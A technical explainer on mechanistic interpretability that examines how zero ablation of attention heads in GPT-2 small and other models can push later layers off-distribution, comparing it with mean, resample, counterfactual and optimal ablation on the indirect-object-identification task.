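# Zero ablation of attention heads and off-distribution activations

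## What does it mean to set an attention head's output to zero?

Zero ablation is a way to find out what one part of a neural network does. A researcher replaces that part's output with zeros, runs the network again, and measures how much worse it performs. This report covers its use on attention heads, which move information from one word of a text to another in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Kadem and Zheng trace its use on heads to a 2019 paper by Michel and colleagues, who zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most of them contributed very little (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, 2026).

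Most of the experiments below use GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a researcher can easily test every head. By convention, "head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

### The residual stream and one head's share of it

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token position it then keeps a running vector (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small), the residual stream. The vector starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it, first the outputs of the layer's heads and then the output of an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. In symbols, for layer $\ell$ and position $i$:

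$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_k h_i^{(\ell,k)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell,k)}$ is the output of head $k$ and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the residual stream does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and it is the only input later layers get. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

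A head computes its output at position $i$ in three steps:

1. It multiplies the residual stream at each position $j$ (after a normalisation) by a matrix $W_V$ and adds a bias $b_V$. The result is a short "value" vector $v_j$, 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small.
2. It averages the value vectors of position $i$ and all earlier positions, using weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and the average is the result vector $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.
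3. It multiplies $r_i$ by its own slice of the layer's output projection, $W_O^h$, which stretches the 64 numbers back to 768.

Put together, the head's output is

$$h_i = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_V x_j + b_V).$$

The attention pattern determines which positions the head reads from. $W_V$ and $W_O^h$ determine what information it takes from those positions and how that information is represented in the residual stream.

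### Where the zero goes

The formula treats heads separately, but the usual code concatenates the 12 result vectors of a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that the two are equivalent, since this product equals the sum of the per-head products, $\sum_h W_O^h r^h$. In the code, the heads can only be told apart before the multiplication, because afterwards each of the 768 output channels can hold a contribution from every head in the layer.

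Zero ablation has to set the head's 64-number slice of the output projection's input to zero. Huang (2026) explains this in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* after finding an existing implementation that instead overwrote a slice of the attention block's final output.

For example, suppose a layer has two heads whose result vectors are single numbers, 2 and 1, and the projection turns them into contributions of (2, 6) and (2, 1) to a two-channel stream. The layer adds their sum, (4, 7). Zeroing the first head before the projection leaves (2, 1), the second head's contribution. Zeroing the first channel after the projection leaves (0, 7), which removes 2 from each head's contribution but keeps the first head's 6 in the second channel.

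The attention weights sum to one, so $b_V$ passes through the averaging unchanged and the head adds the same vector $W_O^h b_V$ on every prompt. Zeroing $r_i$ removes this vector along with the part of the head's output that depends on the prompt. It does not remove the output bias $b_O$, which the model adds after the projection.

A head has an output at every token position, and zero ablation normally sets all of them to zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, leave position 0 alone because it holds the same padding token for every prompt, so the head's output there can't carry information about the text. The other heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the ablation doesn't change their outputs. Every later layer keeps its weights but computes its output from the altered residual stream.

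### The two test beds

Much of the evidence comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The prompts come from 15 sentence templates and a pool of 100 first names. Every prompt can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

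The circuit they propose, meaning the part of the model that carries out the task, has 26 heads in seven classes. Three duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, as do four induction heads, which use the output of two previous-token heads. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it directs attention away from "John". Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction, while two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. The remaining eight are backup name movers, which mostly take over the copying when the regular ones are disabled. The total of 26 depends on a 2% threshold that Wang and colleagues used to decide which heads counted as backups, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They also left all the MLPs intact, so the circuit covers only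 attention heads.

Induction heads are the other test bed, and they matter well beyond IOI. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "river" followed "lamp" earlier, then at the next "lamp" the head attends to "river" and raises its probability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two behaviours on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). In the small models where the mechanism is best understood, it takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head writes into each position which token came just before it, and the induction head uses that information to find a match for the current token. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the output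 of induction heads mainly marks where the first "John" stood.

### Four things to put in a head's place

Zero is only one of the values that can replace a head's output. In a normal run, name mover 9.9 attends mostly to "Mary" at the last position of the Mary-and-John prompt and adds a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". Four common ablations replace the head's output on prompt $x$, written $a(x)$, as follows.

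| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What head 9.9 now adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing, on any prompt |
| Mean | The average of $a$ over a stated set of prompts | A blend that still signals "some name" but favours none in particular |
| Resample | $a(x')$ for an independently drawn prompt $x'$ | Its output on, say, "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ring to", which raises "Anna" |
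| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ strips out the task-relevant information | Its output on "When Alice and Ben went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", where no name repeats and no single answer is right |

A head's output is the sum of an average and a deviation that varies from prompt to prompt, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero ablation with mean ablation. Zero ablation removes both terms, whereas mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. So if $\mu$ is large, the two methods can give very different results even though both delete the same information about the prompt.

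The result then depends on which prompts go into the average. Wang and colleagues used means for their circuit because zero is an arbitrary value and gave them noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, like the Alice, Ben and Carol example, rather than over IOI prompts. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over those prompts would still carry the information that a name was repeated, which is one of the things the circuit is supposed to compute. They also took a separate average for each template, to preserve the grammatical role of each position. This method is a cross between mean and counterfactual ablation, and Li and Janson call it counterfactual mean ablation.

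Li and Janson also divide the methods in the table into "total" and "partial" ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total because the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. Their own proposal, optimal ablation, is also total and inserts whichever constant keeps the loss lowest. Counterfactual ablation is only partial. The Alice, Ben and Carol sentence shares its wording with the original, so the replacement may still contain useful information about it. Counterfactual ablation also requires someone to invent a suitable $\pi$ for each task, and for broad behaviours there may not be one.

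### Removing one head, or removing everything else

People use "ablation" for two different experiments. In a single-head ablation, the researcher replaces one head's output, leaves the rest of the model running, and takes the drop in performance as a measure of that head's importance. In a complement ablation, the researcher keeps a proposed circuit and replaces everything outside it to test whether the circuit is enough on its own.

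Knockout and complement tests can lead to different conclusions about the same heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to low-resource languages, runs both tests on selected sets of heads, using zero ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only one such set retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy, so the set looks close to sufficient. But zeroing the same set reduced accuracy by only 5.6%, so it also looks nearly dispensable. Redundancy would explain this, and so would interference from the other heads that stopped when those other heads were zeroed. The paper allows for both.

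The experiments also differ in how much of the model they change. Zeroing a single head of GPT-2 small alters 1 of 144 head outputs. The IOI circuit covers 1.1% of the model's (head, token position) pairs, so a complement ablation overwrites the other 99% or so at once. If unnatural replacement values do any damage, a complement ablation can do far more of it than zeroing one head.

### Three ways to score the damage

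**Logit difference** is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "Mary" scores 16.0 and "John" 12.5, the difference is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John". If zeroing a head changes the scores to 15.5 and 13.5, the difference drops to 2.0 and the ratio to about 7. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in the intact model over 100,000 IOI prompts. The metric leaves out every other word in the vocabulary, so an ablation that lowered both names by five points and made the model predict "the" would not change the logit difference.

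**Ablation loss gap** is the increase in loss that an ablation causes. Li and Janson measure loss against the intact model's own predictions, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{\text{ablated}}(x)\big)$$

The intact model has a loss of zero on this measure by definition. If it gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the ablated model's loss is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. Unlike logit difference, this measure covers the whole vocabulary. It also counts any change in the model's predictions as damage, even one that improves the answer.

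In complement ablation, which ablates everything outside the circuit, **faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. When everything outside the IOI circuit is mean-ablated, the average logit difference is 0.46 away from the intact model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of normal performance. Because this measure compares two averages, overshooting on some prompts can cancel undershooting on others.

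None of these scores shows why performance fell. In a simple example from Li and Janson, a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart, and is always certain and correct. If the component's information is removed, a sensible output would be 50/50, for a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the component's value is instead replaced with the one from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove all of the original information, so the extra divergence comes from the substituted value.

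Setting a head's output to zero also changes the input to later layers. Huang concedes that this produces an activation the model never encountered in training, and that some of the measured effect could reflect this shift. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head "under complete removal". Neither study measured how much of the drop in performance comes from losing the head's computation and how much comes from giving later layers input unlike anything they were trained on.

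## Why can a zero push later layers outside the activations they were trained on?

Suppose one of a model's activations always lies between 100 and 102. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, uses this case to explain why zero ablation is "arguably unprincipled". Only the variation within that range carries information about the prompt. The 100 is present for every prompt, so later layers may have learned to use it as a bias term, a fixed number that shifts their inputs. Setting the activation to zero removes both the information and the bias, and losing the bias could hurt the model on every task.

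In the notation $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, zero and mean ablation differ by exactly $\mu$ on every prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes mean and resample ablation as deleting information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserving information that is constant across them. The paper presents this as an advantage because a study of one narrow task can then ignore generic work such as processing grammar.

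### An example with one neuron

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A head writes 10 on average along one direction of the residual stream, with a standard deviation of 1. A neuron in a later MLP reads that direction, along with a signal $b$ from some unrelated component, which is $+1.5$ on half the prompts and $-1.5$ on the other half. The neuron adds the two, subtracts 8, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise (a function called ReLU):

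$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 8)$$

| Head's output $a$ | Neuron when $b = +1.5$ | Neuron when $b = -1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, between 9 and 11 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Mean-ablated, 10 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero-ablated, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean ablation stops the neuron from tracking the head's output, but the neuron still distinguishes the two values of $b$. Zero ablation makes the neuron inactive on every prompt, so the model also loses the information about $b$, which the head never carried. A researcher who saw performance fall would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the head.

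A zero can also switch a neuron on. If $a$ is the head's output, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(6 - a)$ outputs 0 unless $a$ drops below 6, which is four standard deviations below its average. Setting $a$ to zero makes the neuron output 6, a value that later layers have never received from it.

### How many standard deviations away is zero?

In the example, zero lies 10 standard deviations from the head's mean. A real head's result vector has 64 numbers, which may vary by different amounts and vary together. The usual generalisation is the Mahalanobis distance,

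$$d = \sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the head's output. It measures distance along each direction in units of how much the output normally varies along that direction. With a single direction it reduces to $|\mu|/\sigma$, or 10 in the example. (The calculation should use the 64-number result vector from before the output projection. The 768-number output varies in at most 64 directions, so its covariance matrix has no inverse.)

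Correlations between channels can greatly change the distance to zero. Take two channels that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If their mean is $(3, 3)$, zero is at distance 3.1. If their mean is $(3, -3)$, zero is at distance 13.4, because reaching it requires one channel to fall by 3 while the other rises by 3, and the two normally rise and fall together. Zero is three standard deviations from each channel's mean in both cases, so separate histograms of the channels would not reveal the difference.

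Whether zero is unusually far from a head's mean output also depends on how far the head's normal outputs are from that mean. If a head's 64 numbers follow a normal distribution, a typical output is about 8 standard deviations from the mean, and 95% of outputs are between 6.6 and 9.4 away. Zero would therefore not be an outlier for the head as a whole at a distance of 3, and would be just outside the usual range at 10. But if all of that distance of 10 lies along one direction, a neuron that reads only that direction receives a value 10 standard deviations from its mean. The effect of a zero therefore depends on which directions the later weights read, which the overall distance doesn't capture.

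### Three routes into later layers

**MLP thresholds.** A neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ applies its activation function to $w \cdot x + b$. If the residual stream $x$ always contains a head's constant $\mu$, this can be rewritten as

$$w \cdot (x - \mu) + (b + w \cdot \mu).$$

The neuron's effective bias is $b + w\cdot\mu$, and the model learned $b$ with $w\cdot\mu$ already present. Zeroing the head subtracts $w\cdot\mu$ from the effective bias of every MLP neuron in the head's layer and all later layers. GPT-2 small has 3,072 such neurons per layer. They use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, so a neuron pushed below its threshold turns off gradually.

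Each layer applies layer normalisation to the residual stream vector before using it. Nanda breaks this into four steps: subtract the average of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, multiply by learned scales, and add a learned bias vector. The division is the only non-linear step, and it means that removing one head's output changes the size of everything else in the normalised vector.

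Suppose the head writes a constant vector of length 10, and the rest of the stream also has length 10 and is at right angles to it. The whole vector then has length $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$. If normalisation scales it to length 1, the rest of the stream has length $10/14.1 \approx 0.71$. With the head set to zero, the rest has length 1.00 after normalisation, so every later layer receives the other components' signals at 1.41 times their usual strength. Mean ablation avoids this because it keeps the constant.

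A constant that large relative to the whole stream would be unusual. The rest of the stream grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m/s)^2}$, where $m$ is the length of the constant and $s$ the length of the rest. For a head whose constant is a tenth as long as the rest, the increase is only 0.5%. This effect should matter mainly for heads with very large constants or when a researcher zeroes many heads together. The rescaling can also help, by acting as a form of self-repair.

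**Attention patterns.** A later head decides where to attend by computing a score for each pair of positions, roughly $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Write each position's vector as $x_i = u_i + \mu$, where $\mu$ is the earlier head's constant, and leave normalisation aside. The score becomes

$$u_i^\top M u_j + u_i^\top M \mu + \mu^\top M u_j + \mu^\top M \mu.$$

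The later head turns these scores into weights with a softmax, which depends only on how the scores differ across candidate positions $j$. The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel, but the third, $\mu^\top M u_j$, varies with $j$. It makes the later head attend more to some positions whatever the current token is, and zeroing the earlier head removes this effect.

A moderate preference has a large effect after the softmax. Suppose a later head has ten positions to choose from, and the constant adds 3 to the score of the first while all the other scores are equal. The first position gets $e^3/(e^3 + 9) \approx 69\%$ of the attention. Without the constant it gets 10%, and the share going to the other nine positions rises from 31% to 90%.

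Olsson and colleagues describe a way to keep a zeroed head from changing where later heads attend. In full ablation, they zero the head and let every later query, key and value change. In pattern-preserving ablation, they first record all the intact model's attention patterns, then run the model again with the head zeroed and force later heads to use the recorded patterns. The ablation can still change what those heads copy.

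*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) applied both versions and obtained similar results, so changes to later attention patterns probably contributed little to its measurements. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar input, because freezing the patterns also blocks real information from the head that shapes later attention, and it doesn't block the other two routes.

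### What happens when many heads go to zero

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task could still harm relevant ones. All components share one residual stream, so removing the constant part of an upstream component's output can shift the input of a relevant head. Replacing the irrelevant component with its mean keeps that constant part, which makes such harm much less likely.

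The problem can grow with the number of heads ablated. Suppose 100 heads each write $0.5 \pm 1$ along the same direction, independently. For any single head, zero is half a standard deviation from the mean, which is an ordinary value. But the total is $50 \pm 10$, because the means add while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of heads. Setting all 100 heads to zero therefore puts the total five standard deviations from its mean. For $n$ such heads, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance is $\sqrt{n}\,|\mu|/\sigma$ standard deviations.

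This is close to a worst case because it requires the heads' means to point the same way. If the means point in unrelated directions, the shift along any one direction stays at half a standard deviation, and if they point in opposite directions, they cancel. Positive correlation between the heads also reduces the distance, because the natural total then varies more.

This sum leaves out a further effect of zeroing heads in several layers. The heads that remain active receive shifted input, so their outputs can also move outside the normal range, and later layers receive both changes. A complement ablation is vulnerable to these shifts because it relies on the few heads left running to work normally.

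### Why a head's average output isn't zero

One reason is that a zero removes constants that the head normally adds to the stream. The value bias contributes the constant $W_O^h b_V$. The bias vector that layer normalisation adds in its fourth step also reaches the head's output, after multiplication by $W_V$ and $W_O^h$. The head also copies constants that earlier components have written into the stream, because a fixed vector present at every position is also present in any weighted average of the positions.

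Attention itself can produce a constant as well. The attention weights must sum to one, so a head has no way of attending to nothing when it finds nothing to do. Nanda suggests that the first token can serve as a resting position, and that a head which looks at it is in effect switched off. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence token there. In a model like GPT-2, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the stream at the first position depends on the first token alone. If every prompt opens with the same token, a head that rests on it writes the same vector every time:

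$$c = W_O^h (W_V x_0 + b_V)$$

If a head rests on every prompt in a set, its output is always $c$, so $\mu = c$ and $\delta(x) = 0$. Mean ablation then changes nothing, but zero ablation removes $c$. Any drop in performance from zero ablation is not due to lost information about the prompt. The size of the effect depends on the length of $c$. If the value vector at the first token is close to zero, the resting head writes almost nothing, and zero is a normal output for it.

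Nanda offers the resting position as an intuition, without measurements. He also notes that some models, including GPT-2, were trained without a beginning-of-sequence token. In those models the resting output would vary with the first word, unless the researcher adds a fixed token to the start of each prompt. Another reason Li and Janson give for leaving the first position unablated is that heads may rest there, reading from it when no other token gives a strong signal.

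A zero might also be less foreign to a model than the head's mean output suggests, because many networks are trained with dropout. Dropout sets activations to zero at random so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Nanda warns that ablation results may be unreliable in such models, because training has made them robust to having activations removed. Attention dropout, one variant, deletes individual attention weights. At a dropout rate of 10%, a head that puts all its weight on a single position outputs exactly zero about one time in ten. Training therefore often produces zeros from the more focused heads, but only at scattered positions. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero at every position at once. For a 15-token prompt, dropout would do that to a head that focused about once in $10^{15}$ passes.

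### How far from zero are real heads?

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the distributions of attention neuron activations in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words. An attention neuron is their term for a single entry of a head's result vector. Most neurons followed a roughly bell-shaped or double-exponential curve centred on zero. A minority, whose size they don't report, did not, including one with two peaks, neither at zero.

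Histograms of single neurons can miss a displacement that is visible only when neurons are considered together, as in the two-channel example above. Without strong correlations, however, small displacements in individual entries don't put zero unusually far from the mean. If each of a head's 64 entries varied independently and had a mean 0.3 standard deviations from zero, zero would be at a Mahalanobis distance of 2.4 from the mean output, while a typical output is at about 8.

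Pochinkov and colleagues then compared replacement values by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10%. They expected damage both from losing what the neurons compute and from the noise caused by pushing the residual stream out of distribution. With half of all attention neurons ablated, the losses were as follows (lower is better, and ± shows the variation between random selections).

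| Model | Intact | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 3.09 ± 0.14 | 3.19 ± 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.43 ± 0.07 | 2.49 ± 0.06 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.19 ± 0.03 | 5.33 ± 0.33 |
| ViT (an image model) | 0.77 | 2.47 ± 0.33 | 2.46 ± 0.17 |

In the three language models, zero ablation increased the loss by about a tenth more than mean ablation did, but there was no difference in the image model. Most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between selections. With 90% ablated, zero ablation did slightly better than mean ablation in Mistral (6.75 against 6.87), although the model had little ability left by then.

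This is fairly strong evidence against the worst case for many simultaneous zeros, in which the constants are large and mostly point the same way. In that case, zeroing half of them should have done far more damage than replacing them with their means. But the neurons came from all over the model and the loss is an average over general text, so a few heads with large constants could easily go unnoticed.

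*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Zeroing them reduced GSM8K performance by 40.6% (± 6.8), and mean-ablating them reduced it by 36.3% (± 5.9). On simple arithmetic the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%. Using zero instead of the mean therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the measured effect at most, and the gap is again within the noise. Zeroing five random heads reduced GSM8K performance by about 6%, with a spread nearly as large, and reduced performance on each of seven other benchmarks by less than 3%. If zeros were harmful in themselves, zeroing random heads should have caused clear harm too.

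Llama models lack two possible sources of a constant, a value bias and a bias vector in their normalisation. This might explain their small gap between zero and mean ablation, although Mistral also lacks both and its gap is proportionally about the same as that of OPT, which has both.

In other cases, the choice between zero and mean ablation has changed the conclusion. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* looks for the head behind an induction feature in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. The two methods identified different heads, and the post's author writes that whether there was a circuit to report depended on which method was used. The test covered only one layer and synthetic "A B … A" sequences.

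*Thinking Sparks!* also got an uninformative result from mean ablation. In a pilot on competition maths problems, it mean-ablated five heads linked to reasoning and, separately, five heads linked to the base model. Each ablation reduced the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper explains that maths prompts vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that no average represents them well, which is part of why it chose zero ablation for its main experiments. But when zero ablation affects two groups of heads differently and mean ablation doesn't, the groups may differ mainly in the constant part of their outputs.

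A small $\mu$ is good evidence that zero and mean ablation will agree, but it doesn't guarantee that either value is typical. Nanda's counterexample is an activation that always lies on a circle around the origin, so its mean is zero but it never takes that value.

### Measuring the divergence directly

A more direct approach is to compare the activations inside the altered model with natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, did this for three other interventions:

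- adding the difference between two groups' average activations;
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates activations using a learned set of features;
- swapping part of an activation between two prompts after a learned rotation, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS).

They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. All three interventions produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a natural baseline was. No comparable measurement has been found for a zeroed attention head, so the evidence on heads is indirect.

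Grant and colleagues also prove that, for almost any shape the natural activations form, swapping coordinates between them will sometimes create unnatural ones. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. Similarly, zero is an ordinary output for a head that is often inactive, but on a prompt where the head would normally be active, combining zero with the rest of the stream may create an activation the model has never produced.

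Leaving the natural range doesn't always matter. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when it doesn't affect later computation. If a weight matrix $W$ maps a shift $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so adding the same number to all 768 channels of GPT-2's residual stream has no effect on any later layer. Removing any part of $\mu$ that has this form therefore has no consequences.

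They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or group of units that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Their example is a small network with three ReLU units, in which a positive total means "class A". Natural class A inputs activate the first or the second unit. The third, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The first two units stay at zero, the third outputs 0.5, and the network outputs "class A". The intervention produces the expected answer through a mechanism the network never uses on natural inputs. When they moved the altered activation back among the natural class A activations, the effect disappeared.

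The neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(6 - a)$ in the earlier example is a hidden pathway of the same kind, and a zero is enough to activate it. In a head ablation, this would usually appear as extra damage. But it could also happen to raise the score of the right answer, which would make the head look less important than it is.

A divergence can also have no effect on one set of prompts and a large effect on another. In an extension of the same network, Grant and colleagues add a context signal that normally has to exceed 1 before the network answers "class C". After the intervention, 0.75 is enough, so the answer stays the same when the signal is 0.5 but changes when it is 0.9. They recommend testing interventions in varied contexts for this reason. Similarly, zeroing a head may be harmless on IOI sentences but still do harm on ordinary text.

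Whether a divergence counts as harmful depends, in their account, on the claim the experiment is meant to support. If the question is whether a model can run without a head, it doesn't matter why performance falls. But if the fall is supposed to measure what the head computes about the prompt, any part of it caused by a missing constant is an error.

The evidence is mixed on whether distance from natural activations indicates how much harm to expect. Grant and colleagues have some evidence that it does. In a synthetic task, alignments that produced larger divergence transferred less well to new classes, and divergence explained 73% of the variation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the idea in real language models and got a much less encouraging result. In GPT-2 small and three larger models, they planted hidden pathways designed to stay inactive on every test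 prompt. They could then switch the pathways off to identify exactly which interventions had depended on them.

Across some 1.4 million interventions, distance from the nearest natural activations did not reliably show which of the interventions that produced the intended answer had worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so interventions that worked through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than those that used the planted pathway. It scored no higher than 0.62 on any task. This evidence suggests that a Mahalanobis distance for each zeroed head would not settle which ablation results to trust.

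Their own method instead limits each neuron in later layers to the range it shows in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, the method scored 0.82 to 1.00 at detecting wrong-mechanism cases. When only the combination of values was unnatural, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

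Liu and Chen also ran the check on models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, under a version of DAS that they had barred from using the genuine signal. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare under the usual interventions in GPT-2, the model used in most work on IOI. But Liu and Chen did not test zero ablation, which inserts a vector of zeros, whereas most of their interventions insert values derived from natural activations.

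## How much does zero ablation inflate the importance of single heads on indirect object identification?

Wang and colleagues dismiss zero ablation in one short paragraph. They suggest it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model use a head's average output as a bias term, as in Nanda's example. The paragraph cites no figure or table comparing zero ablation with mean ablation, so readers can't judge how bad the noise was. Noise also differs from inflation because it would make some heads look too important and others not important enough, rather than making most of them look too important.

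The main numbers come from Li and Janson, who applied six ablation methods to the same components of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson first ask how well the model could perform at best without a given component, with the rest of the model held fixed. A replacement value can push performance below that level, so they distinguish the damage caused by losing the component from the additional damage caused by the replacement value.

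Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. When a researcher ablates name mover 9.9, the head no longer passes "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and the prediction gets worse to the extent that nothing else supplies the name. A measure of importance is supposed to capture this damage.

Spoofing is damage from whatever the replacement value inserts, and it can happen in two ways:

- The model treats the prompt as if it were a different one. If head 9.9's output comes from a sentence about Anna and Tom, it raises the score of "Anna", who doesn't appear in the original sentence.
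- The inserted value contradicts what the rest of the model still represents, so the model treats the prompt in a way it never treated any training input. Suppose an induction head normally marks where the first "John" stood, and its replacement marks a position that holds "the". Later heads then receive a combination of signals that training never prepared them for, and their own outputs may become incoherent.

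The usual worry about off-distribution activations corresponds to the second of these. Li and Janson think "off-distribution" is a poor test for internal components because the activations in a network almost determine one another. Changing one activation alone nearly always produces a combination with a probability close to zero, so every ablation would fail the test. Their distinction is more lenient in that a harmless divergence, in Grant and colleagues' sense, doesn't count as spoofing, but stricter in that the output from the Anna sentence does, even though the head routinely produces such outputs.

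### The smallest loss gap a fixed replacement can give

Optimal ablation is an attempt to minimize spoofing. Let $g(a)$ be the ablation loss gap when the same vector $a$ replaces the component's output on every prompt. Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that minimizes $g$.

The proof that no input-independent replacement can do better is short. Zero ablation has a gap of $g(0)$ and mean ablation has a gap of $g(\mu)$, and neither can be below the minimum, $g(a^*)$. Resample ablation inserts a random value $A$, but it draws $A$ independently of the prompt. Its gap is therefore the average of $g$ over the possible draws, and an average can't be below the minimum either:

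$$\mathbb{E}_A\,[\,g(A)\,] \;\ge\; g(a^*)$$

The argument fails for counterfactual ablation because the inserted value depends on the prompt. The gap is therefore not an average of $g$, and it could in principle be smaller than the optimal gap.

The neuron from the earlier example, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 8)$, shows how the methods compare. Suppose the head's output $a$ is either 9 or 11, the unrelated signal $b$ is either $-1.5$ or $+1.5$, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the loss is the squared change in the neuron's output, the average losses are:

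| Replacement for $a$ | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero) | 7.19 |
| 9 or 11 at random (resample) | 1.56 |
| 10 (mean) | 0.81 |
| 10.125 (optimal) | 0.80 |

The ablations in all four rows remove the same information, which is whether $a$ was 9 or 11. On Li and Janson's reasoning, at most 0.80 of the loss under zero ablation therefore comes from deletion, and the other 6.39 comes from spoofing. The mean is nearly optimal here because the neuron is linear over most of the relevant range. They note that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the component's output. In a real transformer, the later computation is highly non-linear, and the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

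For GPT-2, the constants come from gradient descent starting at the mean, so the true minimum could be slightly lower than the reported one. The optimal gap may also still contain some spoofing, because a component that always conveys strong and exact information may have no value that represents "unknown" to later layers.

### What the six methods gave

Li and Janson separately ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small and measured the ablation loss gap each time.

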